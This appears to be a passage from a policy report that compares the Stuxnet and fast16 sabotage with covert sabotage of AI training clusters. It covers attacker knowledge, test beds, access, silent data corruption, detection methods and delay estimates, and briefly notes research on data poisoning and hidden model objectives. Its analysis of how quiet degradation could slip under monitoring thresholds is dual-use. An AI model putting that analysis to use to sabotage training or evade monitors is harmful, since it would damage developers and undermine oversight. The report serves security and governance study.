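American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the known files. This is only weak evidence against Iran as the target, because intelligence agencies believed between 2003 and 2005 that the work was continuing, and the attackers would have acted on what they believed then. Albright thinks Iran did continue, at a much smaller scale and with computer simulations alone. The simulations would then have mattered more to Iran, because it had no physical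 tests to check them against. If the 2007 assessment is right, however, there may have been little left to sabotage.

Later Iranian modelling is weaker evidence of who was running LS-DYNA in 2005. The 2015 nuclear agreement barred Iran from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) says that many recent Iranian studies disregard the ban. Those studies show only a continuing interest in the subject.

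### What fast16 required

Fast16's developers needed as much expertise as Stuxnet's, in a different subject, but no plant to practise on.

| Requirement | Stuxnet | Fast16 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Cascade layout, device labels, controller models, normal operation | Software releases in use and the models the engineers chose |
| Specialists | Centrifuge and control-system engineers | Weapons physicists and programmers who could read compiled simulation software |
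| Test bed | Running centrifuges, probably with real gas | Copies of the simulation programs on ordinary computers |
| Entry | An agent for the early version; probably contractors for later ones | Unknown; it then spread across the local network |
| Keeping up with changes | New information whenever Iran altered the plant | New rules whenever the engineers changed release |

Compared with Stuxnet, Fast16 saved its developers the most effort in testing. They could have run the real programs, tampered with them and compared the results with those of an untouched copy, much as Symantec did in 2026. They would not have needed Libyan centrifuges or a laboratory to spin them in. But they needed to know what a plausible weapon simulation looked like and how far they could alter its results, which few people outside a weapons programme would have known. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that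 the expertise and human effort were "massive".

They also needed steady information from inside. Zetter suggests that somebody may have told the developers whenever the engineers switched to a different release. More likely, the developers already had access to the network and could see which programs an infected computer held, though that too is a guess. Symantec's researchers say that both operations had to reach isolated and secure environments. The published descriptions of fast16's code do not show how it got in, but it could not have spread as it did if the engineers' own network had been well protected.

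### Falsified results as a form of sabotage

Stuxnet also fed its victims false data, but only to hide what it was doing to the rotors, whereas falsifying data was fast16's whole attack. It left no broken equipment to replace or examine. A victim who found the malware could have reinstalled the software on clean computers and run the simulations again. They would still have lost the time spent on wrong answers and had to decide which earlier results to trust.

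Fast16 is therefore the closer precedent for attacking computation. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Stuxnet when they described covertly degrading a training run, because fast16 was still unexplained in 2025, but such an attack is more like falsifying a simulation than cracking a centrifuge. SentinelOne calls fast16 a harbinger of attacks on very expensive calculations of national importance, such as those in physics, cryptography and nuclear research. A training run is also a very expensive calculation. The attackers would again put their effort into understanding software, and they could test their work on equipment like the victim's without building a uranium plant.

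Sabotaging AI training differs from sabotaging these simulations because the results are checked differently. A simulated explosion has a right answer, which engineers could easily find by running a second copy of LS-DYNA on a clean computer. Nobody knows in advance how good a trained model will be, and repeating the training run to check it takes as much compute as the original, which favours the saboteur. But a developer can test the model directly and would at least see that it was disappointing, even without knowing why, whereas the engineers in Albright's account could not set off a bomb to check their figures. Whether training would absorb or expose smaller errors is a separate question.

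The software also differs. Fast16 attacked commercial programs that thousands of people ran unmodified, so the attackers could get the same builds and study them. Even so, they needed nine or ten groups of rules to keep up with new versions. Attackers could not buy a copy of training software that a team writes itself, and their information about it would go out of date much faster if the team changed it during a project.

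Fast16 stayed unexplained for about 21 years, four times as long as Stuxnet 0.5. That made it excellent covert sabotage but useless as a threat, because the engineers whose results it falsified may never have known there was an attacker.

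## Which of Stuxnet's requirements would apply to a GPU cluster

Stuxnet's attackers had to learn how Natanz worked, test their code on running centrifuges, write a payload for that one plant and get it inside. Someone who wanted to sabotage an AI training run would face the same four tasks, but their difficulty would differ. They could learn the basics from public documents and run small tests on rented machines. The private details of one company's system would be much harder to get, and a full-size rehearsal would be very expensive.

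| Requirement | At Natanz | At a GPU cluster | Compared with Natanz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Plant details were secret; attackers needed stolen files or human sources | Manuals and source code for the common parts are public; the company's training code, settings and monitoring are private | Easier to start, still hard to finish |
| Test bed | Running centrifuges, which few governments had | Anyone can rent a few processors; a week on 100,000 would cost roughly 100 million dollars or more | Much easier when small, harder at full size |
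| Target-specific code | Checks for labels, layout and equipment found only at Natanz | Common parts let one piece of code reach many clusters, including the attacker's own side | Wider reach, but harder to single out one target |
| Access | Isolated plant; an agent or contractors carried the code in | Many staff, suppliers and outside connections, unless the owner isolates the cluster | Probably easier at present |
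| Keeping knowledge up to date | Pipes and equipment changed over months or years | Training code may change every week | Harder, unless the attacker keeps a connection |

### Public parts and private parts

Hendrycks and colleagues call preparing cyberattacks on AI datacentres a "tame" problem, one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success, unlike "wicked" problems such as deciding when to escalate. This is fair for much of a cluster, because its owner bought the same products as other buyers.

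*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released for comment in July, describes these products. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the processors within a rack, and another network joins the racks. Programmers use Nvidia's processors through its own software layer, CUDA, and build and train models with libraries such as PyTorch. Slurm and Kubernetes distribute the work among the machines. Nearly all of this software runs on Linux. Nvidia publishes manuals for CUDA, and the source code of PyTorch, Slurm, Kubernetes and Linux is public. By contrast, Iran kept its controller models secret, even from the IAEA.

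Training a large model is also more widely understood than enriching uranium. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, use the industry term "process comprehension" for a nearly complete understanding of how a plant works. They consider gaining it the most laborious but surest way to prepare an attack. Few people outside the enrichment industry had that understanding of a centrifuge cascade, whereas many engineers know how to train a large model, and a state with its own AI companies could ask some of them.

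A saboteur would still need to know how the target company trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how developers could protect their techniques, found that this knowledge is spread across code on laptops, internal documents, messages and people's memories. Some of it could be passed on in a short conversation. But a complete training system built for one company can take tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it harder to steal than a single idea.

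Hardware can be private too. Google designs its own processors, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. Huawei, in China, makes the Ascend, which uses Huawei's own software layer in place of CUDA. Google and Amazon rent their chips to customers, so outsiders can study them, but customers can't learn from a rented TPU how Google schedules its own largest jobs. Ascend chips are harder to get outside China. PyTorch can run on all three through adapters, so even clusters with custom chips may share some software with Nvidia ones.

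Information about monitoring may be the least public part of what an attacker would need. At Natanz, the attackers had to know how often certain valves normally opened, which they could not have learned from drawings. For a cluster, an attacker would need to know what its engineers consider a normal week: how many machines fail, how much the speed varies, and which warnings they ignore. Guo and Tomlinson describe monitoring and detecting unusual activity as major tasks of an AI datacentre, but alarm settings differ from one owner to the next. An attacker could probably disrupt a cluster using mostly public knowledge, but would need this private information to degrade a run for weeks without anyone suspecting it. The claim that the problem is tame is therefore weakest for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues compare with Stuxnet.

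The buildings are easy to find. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI power for which researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven leading datacentres in the United States and China. One of the eleven, Project Rainier in Indiana, has computing power equal to about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. It is among the largest known targets, and it uses Amazon's Trainium chips rather than Nvidia's. The researchers' paper, *AI Sovereignty* (2026), compares such sites to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

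An attacker needs only a datacentre's address to target it with a missile or a drone. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Covert sabotage also requires knowing which machines are working on which project, because a datacentre may train several models and serve thousands of customers, whereas Natanz had a single purpose. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a government may not be able to tell how advanced a rival's project is, even if it knows where the work takes place. They also expect that developers could hide datacentres or spread training over several of them.

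### Small tests and full-size tests

Anyone with a credit card can rent an AI processor. Slides from a 2026 talk at SoCal Linux Expo, an open-source software conference, list the Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for training, at 30,000 to 40,000 dollars to buy or 5 to 12 dollars an hour to rent. The next table scales up those prices. Large customers may pay less, and the purchase prices don't include buildings, networks or power.

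| Test bed | Rent for one week | Price of the processors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 processors (one server) | 7,000 to 16,000 dollars | 240,000 to 320,000 dollars |
| 2,048 processors | 1.7 to 4.1 million dollars | 61 to 82 million dollars |
| 100,000 processors | 84 to 202 million dollars | 3 to 4 billion dollars |

One server would be enough to test whether tampered software runs and how it changes a calculation. That is probably most of the testing that fast16 needed.

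The 2,048 processors in the middle row would be a serious expense for anyone but a government or a large company, yet they are only 2 per cent of a 100,000-processor cluster. Some behaviour appears only at large scale. Guo and Tomlinson explain that as a cluster grows, the constant exchange of results between processors creates sudden bursts of traffic and congestion. Engineers tune the network for tens of thousands of processors working together. A test on one server could not show how a disturbance would spread through such a network, or whether the engineers would notice it.

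Even a government willing to pay could not easily rent 100,000 processors in one place. The same slides mention a fleet of 250,000 processors spread over 32 datacentres, an average of about 7,800 each. The owner would also have to remove its other customers, who would ask why.

A state whose companies train large models already has full-size clusters to test on, whereas no government hostile to Iran had a full-size IR-1 plant. It could borrow a cluster for a test, which would interrupt training for a week or so. But engineers from the company that owned the cluster would have to know something about the test, and they are not bound by the secrecy rules of a weapons laboratory. The borrowed cluster might also use different processors from the target's. An American cluster of Nvidia chips would be a poor copy of a Chinese one built on Ascend, and even a cluster with the same chips would lack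 the target's private code.

How much rehearsal an attacker needs depends on their goal. An attacker who wants to cause a visible stoppage might accept a good deal of uncertainty. Cary and Cebul describe two industrial cases in which poor preparation spoiled a more delicate operation. In 2014, malware meant only to gather information reportedly set off an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant. In 2017, a programming error in an attack on a Saudi oil and gas plant triggered a safety shutdown before the attackers could do any lasting damage. A botched attack on a cluster might attract less attention, since clusters often break down anyway, but attackers who could not rehearse at full size would not know in advance what kind of failure they would cause.

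### Why standard parts cut both ways

Industrial plants also contain standard equipment. According to Cary and Cebul, ten companies held 67 per cent of the market for factory automation in 2019, and Siemens alone held 20 per cent. Yet two factories that make the same product can have very different control systems, because engineers fit each system to the building, local rules and the existing machinery. The 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia targeted a safety device that 18,000 other sites used, but the attackers would have had to modify the malware before using it at any of them.

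AI clusters resemble one another more than factories do because they all do much the same arithmetic, often with the same libraries. A flaw in a common library could affect many clusters at once. An attacker would not have to repeat all of the work for every target, so Slayton's argument that each new plant has to be studied from scratch applies less strongly to clusters.

But common software also has many people looking at it. Guo and Tomlinson mention that in December 2022 someone slipped a malicious package in among those that a test version of PyTorch installs automatically. PyTorch's maintainers discovered it within days. Stuxnet 0.5 and fast16, which were on far fewer computers, went unexplained for years. The quick discovery suggests that popular software is a bad place to hide something for years, but it is weak evidence that maintainers catch everything, because nobody can count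 the packages they have missed.

Routine maintenance might also disable an attack on a GPU cluster, because the maintainers of Linux and PyTorch regularly fix flaws and rewrite code that the attack could depend on. By contrast, Siemens could not quickly remove the controller functions that Stuxnet used, because its customers needed them.

The attacker would also have to avoid harming everyone else. Stuxnet could do that because Natanz was easy to tell apart from other plants. Standard clusters are harder to tell apart, because from the inside, 10,000 Nvidia processors running PyTorch in an American company may look very much like 10,000 in a Chinese one. The code would need details that only the target has, such as something in the company's own software, and the attacker would have to steal those first. Standard parts therefore save less work for an attacker who is more careful about whom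 they hit.

Cary and Cebul describe how the malware that caused the 2016 blackout in Kyiv made up for missing information by guessing device names on the network until it found devices it could control. This worked because its operators wanted to switch off whatever they found. Guessing would help much less in finding one company's training run among many similar ones, and a wrong guess could damage an ally's run.

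### What rival states share

American and Chinese AI developers depend on much of the same hardware and software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on Nvidia processors. Developers in both countries use PyTorch and Linux, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips. A state that spread sabotage code through one of these shared parts would risk its own companies' training runs along with its rival's. Once someone discovered the code, the fix would also reach everyone, including the rival, much as Iran got free advice from security researchers after Stuxnet.

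This shared dependence probably restrains attacks on the common parts more than attacks on one company's private systems. It doesn't protect a developer from its own insiders, because an insider's changes need not spread. The restraint is also weaker when one country relies on the shared part more than the other does. If China moved most of its training to Ascend, sabotage of Nvidia's software would hurt China less, and American planners would have less to fear from attacking Huawei's. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China encourage that shift, so they may gradually weaken a reason for both sides to hold back.

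A supplier can also refuse to sell instead of resorting to sabotage. In Help Net Security's summary of the Maryland and Sandia model, a country that cannot make its own AI chips is like one that buys fighter aircraft it could not build, because the seller can cut it off. The United States can therefore slow a Chinese project that depends on American technology by openly refusing to sell, without test beds, spies or the risk of being discovered as Stuxnet was. Refusing to sell does nothing about chips the rival already has, however, and it stops working once the rival can make its own.

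### Access

An attacker could get into a company that trains AI models through its staff, its suppliers, its network connections or the data it collects from outside. Natanz also had staff and suppliers, but its controllers almost certainly had no connection to the internet.

Neither Iran nor the leading AI companies have said how many people could reach the relevant systems, so the numbers can't be compared directly. The kind of access matters more than the number of people. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), junior researchers and engineers are a risk because they work directly on training systems, data and model weights, while their actions attract less notice than an executive's. A technician at Natanz could touch a centrifuge but had no ordinary reason to rewrite the controller's program, whereas AI engineers change training code as part of their normal job.

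RAND has published the most detailed assessments. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct types of attack that might be used to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the assessment. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the work to the theft of techniques and know-how and counted 44 types. Most of the new entries reflect people's ability to memorise an idea and talk about it, so the longer list does not show that theft became easier between 2024 and 2026.

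Both reports sort attackers into five categories by the effort they can make. The fourth is roughly 100 experienced people working for a year with 10 million dollars, and the world's leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year. The fifth is about 1,000 people working for several years with up to a billion dollars, which only a handful of top-priority operations receive. Stuxnet probably belongs between these two categories or in the fifth, since its preparation took at least two years and the whole operation probably cost well over 10 million dollars. If sabotaging a cluster takes a fourth-category effort, a leading state could attempt it repeatedly, but if it takes a fifth-category effort, the state would have to choose its targets carefully.

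Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists in AI and security which routes to theft were most feasible. The specialists worried most about people, including former employees and staff who say too much in casual conversation. They thought that even amateurs could exploit weaknesses in the outside software that developers use, but that less capable attackers would find it much harder to tamper with hardware before delivery. These are informed opinions from a small group. Sabotage also requires getting a change in rather than getting information out, so protections against theft may do little against sabotage, and vice versa. For example, Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security datacentres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. That would slow the theft of a large file of weights, but a harmful change to a program could be too small for the limit to slow it much.

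The theft ratings are still relevant to sabotage because an attacker would learn about the non-public parts of the target through theft. An attacker who could read the code might also be able to change it, but many companies let far more people read code than change it, and require a second person to approve each change.

A cluster usually has more connections than Natanz did. Guo and Tomlinson describe a datacentre that brings in outside training data, lets staff and administrators log in, and often answers requests from paying customers. Companies that train one model across several sites also have to link their internal networks over long distances. The owner can cut some of these connections, and the draft mentions physically isolating systems as an option, but each cut makes the work slower or less convenient.

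An attacker could influence training through outside data without entering the company. Help Net Security reports research in which corrupting a language model took a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, however much other data the model had seen, and calls this a low-cost method of sabotage. I think that overstates it, because the best-known experiments of this kind taught a model to respond badly to one trigger phrase, which is very different from making it worse at everything. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but the feasibility of such tampering in practice "has not been established". *AI Integrity* ranks hidden objectives as a harder goal than simple degradation, so doubts about them do not settle whether a state could spoil a training run.

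Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that AI companies make security commitments voluntarily and follow inconsistent approaches. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers could probably reach the third of their five levels of protection while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. The fourth and fifth would require measures such as isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and perhaps government help. The highest level should plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to write requirements for that level, but its publication does not show that anyone has met them.

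A state guarded Natanz and kept it secret, so a typical AI company is probably easier to get into today. Better security would narrow that gap, and MAIM depends on some of it remaining. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's projects. Developers have little reason to aim for that level of security. A company that hardens its systems against Chinese spies will also make sabotage harder for China, even if its own government would prefer to leave the systems vulnerable for the sake of stability.

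The difficulty of getting in is also only one of the things that hold states back. *AI Integrity* rates states as the most likely attackers of American AI companies, but notes that getting caught would bring diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. Stuxnet's attackers faced a weaker opponent, whereas China and the United States could each do the other serious harm in return.

### Knowledge that expires

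The attackers let Stuxnet 0.5 keep spreading until the plant data in its known copy was at least 19 months old, so they evidently thought Natanz changed slowly enough for the data to remain useful. A team that changed its training software every week would have done so more than 80 times in that period.

Most of those changes would not affect any particular attack. If each weekly change had a 5 per cent chance of disabling the sabotage code, the chance that the code still worked would be 81 per cent after four weeks, 26 per cent after half a year and about half of one per cent after two years, the minimum time Stuxnet took to prepare. With a 1 per cent chance per change, the figure after two years would be 35 per cent. These rates are invented for illustration, but they show that the attack's dependence on private details matters as much as how often those details change. Code that relied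 on one company's own software would be closer to the 5 per cent case, and code that relied only on a widely used feature would be closer to the 1 per cent case.

The methods change as well as the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, improved techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They expect some techniques to give their owners an advantage for only weeks and others for years. An attacker who had studied how a company trained its last model might find that the next one used different processors and a rewritten system.

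Some parts of a cluster change much more slowly. The owner keeps the processors for years, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in a component's built-in software can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. A team may also avoid changing its training code during an expensive run, for fear of breaking something. That would give an attacker a steadier target for some weeks or months, but only after the run had begun, leaving less time to prepare and less of the run to spoil.

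Continuing access would solve much of the problem. Unlike Stuxnet 0.5 inside Natanz, malware in a connected cluster could in principle report each change to its operators and receive new code. But every exchange creates traffic, and datacentre security staff look for traffic to unfamiliar addresses.

Isolating the cluster would remove that option. Stuxnet's later versions took a median of 26 days just to reach an Iranian firm. A training team that changed its system weekly would have made three or four changes in that time, so the saboteur's code would arrive written for an outdated version of the system.

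## How training clusters absorb, reveal or miss damage

Sabotage code that reached a GPU cluster in time would still need something to damage. Stuxnet's target at Natanz was the rotor of the IR-1 centrifuge, which was scrap once it cracked under strain. A cluster has no single part like that. Processors slow down or switch off when they overheat, operators expect machines to fail several times a day, and the software can restart a run from a saved copy. The closest equivalent to the rotor is the partly trained model, because an error in its numbers can affect all later training.

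### Power and cooling

Industrial controllers also run the pumps, valves and electrical equipment of large datacentres, so these systems are the part of a cluster that most resembles Natanz. A rack of AI processors draws 30 to 250 kilowatts, according to Help Net Security, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has used only liquid cooling for training since 2018.

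A processor that gets too hot slows down, and if that is not enough it shuts down, so losing cooling would not harm it the way excess speed harmed a centrifuge rotor. *TrainMover* (2024) lists overheating and power limits among the ordinary interruptions of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the speed of Meta's training run varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat. An attack on cooling would therefore mostly delay training, though the pumps and power equipment might be less well protected than the processors.

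Cooling trouble would also be conspicuous. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), Meta's engineers classified 678 unexpected interruptions of a training job on about 32,000 GPUs and attributed two to the cooling system. Routine breakdowns would therefore not provide cover for sabotaged cooling as they did for Stuxnet at Natanz, because engineers who lost cooling several times in a month would look for a cause at once. Hendrycks and colleagues count cyberattacks on cooling and power plants among the overt measures in MAIM, and Meta's data suggest they are right.

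### Spare machines

AI servers probably fail more often than IR-1 centrifuges did. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware fails at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many failures need repair by the vendor. If the rate refers to whole machines, 24 to 60 fail each year for every 100 in use, compared with up to ten for every 100 IR-1s. But a failed server often needs only a restart or a new part, and a spare can do its work in the meantime.

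Operators plan for hardware failures by keeping spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers, with four more in reserve, that had hardware trouble almost every week. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from the Delta supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity. Google's newest training system, Ironwood, has 9,216 processors in 144 blocks. Four large jobs use 128 blocks, which leaves 16 spares, or 11 per cent. Optical switches, which steer light with tiny mirrors, can replace a broken block with a spare without anyone moving a cable.

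Iran may have had no such cushion. If the Institute for Science and International Security was right that Iran had materials for only 2,000 to 5,000 more IR-1s, replacing each broken machine used up part of a fixed supply. A company that can buy processors freely has no comparable limit, but a developer cut off by export controls is closer to Iran's position. Spare servers also don't help when the fault is in equipment all the servers share, such as the building's power supply, and the delay then depends on how long that equipment takes to repair.

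### The interruptions that large runs already survive

In 2024 Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, roughly one every three hours, and about 78 per cent of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The hardware failure rate often quoted in later papers, one every 2.7 or 2.8 hours, comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

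Meta's more recent job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total at eight GPUs to a server. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 on the same basis, so the rate seems to have fallen by around 40 per cent.

The most common cause of failure at Meta also changed. Faulty GPU computation used to be first but is now fourth, at 7.4 per cent, because engineers fixed particular faults and quickly removed bad processors. Memory is now first, at 23 per cent, although Cui found memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. A cluster's weakest part may not stay the weakest for long, unlike the IR-1's rotor.

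Despite the interruptions, operators report using most of their time productively:

- ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97 per cent of the time, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*.
- *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 98.48 per cent availability on tens of thousands of processors, in a run that finished within 30 days.
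- Google reported 97 per cent for its first Gemini model and 93 per cent for Gemini 2.5, which it trained across several datacentres.
- Meta's 32,000-GPU job reached 95 to 97 per cent.

These are the developers' own figures, and they may define productive time differently. Still, by Meta's numbers, nine interruptions a day together waste 3 to 5 per cent of the time, so an ordinary failure wastes roughly five to eight minutes.

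This will be harder to sustain on larger clusters. Meta's engineers estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each restart takes ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes are productive, or 44 per cent. The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic, since *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes, and scaling up the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job gives one every 50 minutes.

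Meta's solution was to divide the processors into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a server fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. On about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised productive time to 80 per cent. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that a similar change at Google cut the delay from an interruption to tens of seconds. Engineers had previously waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines.

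### Checkpoints and restart

After a crash, the software detects that the run has stopped, finds the faulty machine, brings in a spare and loads the last checkpoint onto every processor. The run then repeats the work done since that checkpoint.

A checkpoint holds the model's weights and the other values the software needs to continue exactly where it left off. Wan and colleagues report that checkpoints are commonly saved every 30 minutes or 100 training steps, because copying the files to distant storage is slow. ByteDance now keeps copies close to the processors and can save one at every step with less than 0.9 per cent extra time. Google kept spare copies in the processors' memory when training its first Gemini model, which helped to raise productive time from 85 to 97 per cent, according to *Gemini* (2023).

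Finding the faulty machine can take longer than loading a checkpoint. When a failure leaves an error message, ByteDance notices it in about a minute and finds its source in two to 15 minutes. A run that hangs without a message may wait 30 or 60 minutes before the software times out, and one such case took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose.

### Silent data corruption

A defective processor sometimes returns a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The defect may have escaped the factory's tests or developed with age, and it may show only at certain temperatures or voltages.

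Published rates are fairly similar. Google expected such an event every week or two when it trained the first Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to silent corruption, or one every nine days. In the 32,000-GPU job, engineers attributed 37 interruptions to numerical faults and traced them all to seven servers. If the job stopped nine times a day, its 678 interruptions cover about 74 days, so a new bad server appeared roughly every ten days. All three figures count only faults somebody noticed or expected to notice.

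One bad server can spoil the work of all the others, because the processors add their results together at each step and a wrong contribution reaches every copy of the model. The total does not show which server the error came from. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, points out that a checkpoint saved afterwards may also contain the error. If it does, restoring the newest checkpoint brings the damage back.

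Corruption is easiest to notice when it produces an invalid value, one that the software cannot treat as a number. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study that simulated faults in a GPU's circuits, separates these values from results that are merely wrong, which an alarm for invalid values misses. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers needed several hours to several days to find the cause of such problems.

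### How much wrong arithmetic training tolerates

Training tolerates a good deal of hardware error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained the same model on each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests and on a healthy one. The largest error in the gradient, the calculated direction and size of the next change to the weights, was 5.1 per cent of the gradient's correct size. The loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, looked almost the same on every server, but the models' weights drifted steadily apart.

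Drift in the weights doesn't necessarily harm a model, because training on the same data in a different order also produces different weights. Ma and colleagues then adapted a finished model to new tasks on the faulty servers. Most results were about as accurate as those from the healthy server. But on one server the loss jumped near the end, and the model got every question in one test wrong. The experiments probably overstate the risk to a large run in one respect, since all the arithmetic ran on the faulty server.

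*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated a persistent fault in one of 16 GPUs and completed 7,664 training runs. Between 57 and 76 per cent of them, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1 per cent of the quality of a fault-free run, and fault-free runs themselves differ by up to that much. Faults that struck in at most one training step in 100 had no measurable effect on quality, and harm appeared when they struck in one step in 20 or more.

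In one group of runs with a fault at every step, the median model was almost normal, but the worst 5% scored at least six times worse on prediction. Some models with nearly normal prediction scores did worse on two language tests, so monitoring the loss alone can miss damage. The larger of the study's two models had only 355 million weights. Meta's had more than 5,000 times as many, so the same thresholds may not apply to it.

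### How operators find hidden faults

Most checks repeat a calculation and compare the answers. Google once needed many hours to find a machine that was corrupting results, and then had to repeat many training steps. Its newer system immediately repeats any step whose measurements look suspicious and compares a short summary of each processor's results. The system can catch a fault only if the fault disturbs those measurements.

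Ironwood covers part of this gap by repeating a random sample of operations when its circuits would otherwise be idle, whether or not anything looks wrong. Jouppi and colleagues say this has found defective chips that every other test had missed. The LongCat-Flash developers also run checks in idle phases. Meta's engineers repeat the same short training job on single servers and look for any server whose checkpoint differs.

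In SCOUT, Wang proposes comparing processors that should be doing identical work and suspecting any that disagrees with the majority. The same comparison can certify a checkpoint as clean, so operators know which copy to restore. SCOUT also watches for stalled runs from a separate program, because a monitor inside the training software may stop working when the software does. Langner recommended a similarly independent tool for Natanz. SCOUT is new and the work of one researcher, so there is less evidence for it than for methods Google and Meta already use.

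A majority vote works only if most processors are right, which is a reasonable assumption for random defects. It would not expose a deliberate change to software that every processor runs, just as a second infected computer would have repeated fast16's wrong answers. Comparing results with those from a trusted copy of the software is the defence against such a change. ByteDance can return to earlier code to see whether a new version caused a problem, and its engineers sometimes repeat a few steps after a restart to check that the loss matches exactly.

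### A crash and a hidden fault in the same run

Suppose a training run is planned to last 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. A crash would lose at most an hour of computation, plus the time to restart. Suppose instead that a hidden fault starts on day 20. The table shows the most computing time it could waste, assuming the developer repeats all the work since the last clean checkpoint and ignoring the time spent searching for the fault.

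| Event | Work to repeat | New finishing day |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | up to 1 hour | 90 |
| Hidden fault, found on day 21 | up to 1 day | 91 |
| Hidden fault, found on day 50 | up to 30 days | 120 |
| Hidden fault, found on day 50, but no checkpoint known to be clean | up to 50 days | 140 |
| Hidden fault, found when the run ends | up to 70 days | 160 |

It would take 720 crashes at an hour each to match the 30 days. The developer might lose less than 30 days if it judged the damage slight and carried on, which the tolerance experiments suggest would often be reasonable. It would lose more if it had deleted every checkpoint from before day 30, because it would have to start again.

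### Loud damage and quiet damage

Engineers repair obvious damage quickly because it stops the run and usually leaves a trace. Over three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in its training jobs. About 72 per cent produced a clear sign, such as an error message, and 17 per cent were deliberate restarts by engineers. Only 11 per cent were hangs, slowdowns or invalid values without an obvious source.

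Quiet damage must be large enough to matter but still pass for ordinary trouble, a limit Lindsay also saw at Natanz. A 2 per cent slowdown, about the size of Meta's midday dip, would delay a 90-day run by less than two days. Delaying it by 30 days would require slowing it by a quarter throughout. Meta would probably notice that, since it collects timing data from every GPU every five to 20 seconds. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused hangs, its diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time.

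Sabotage would be easier to hide in less closely monitored clusters. Wang cites a five-month record in which slow machines affected 42.5 per cent of jobs and wasted 10.4 per cent of the GPU time. In another study, slow components stretched large jobs to 1.34 times their normal length on average. At that rate, a run that should take 90 days would take about 31 days longer, even without sabotage.

Lowering the model's quality has a similar limit. A shortfall of 1 per cent would be hard to tell apart from the ordinary differences between runs, at least in models as small as those Tyagi and colleagues trained. Developers might notice a larger one when they test the model during the run, which is how Meta detected some of its silent corruption. A saboteur would also have trouble predicting the size of the shortfall, because the same kind of fault left most of the simulated runs unharmed and ruined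 others.

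## How long sabotage would delay an AI project

A ruined training run delays its developer by at most the length of the run, usually weeks or a few months. To delay the project longer, a saboteur would have to ruin one run after another or destroy the chips. The longest estimates of delay are for destroying the chips, the method least like Stuxnet.

In the example of the 90-day run, a fault that stayed hidden until the last day wasted up to 70 days. At that rate, a saboteur would need six successes to delay the developer by a year, each unnoticed until the run ended. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, because each attack uses up a method and prompts the victim to improve its defences. The saboteur might eventually run out of methods that work, and a deterrent based on them would then fail.

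### A model of strikes on computing power

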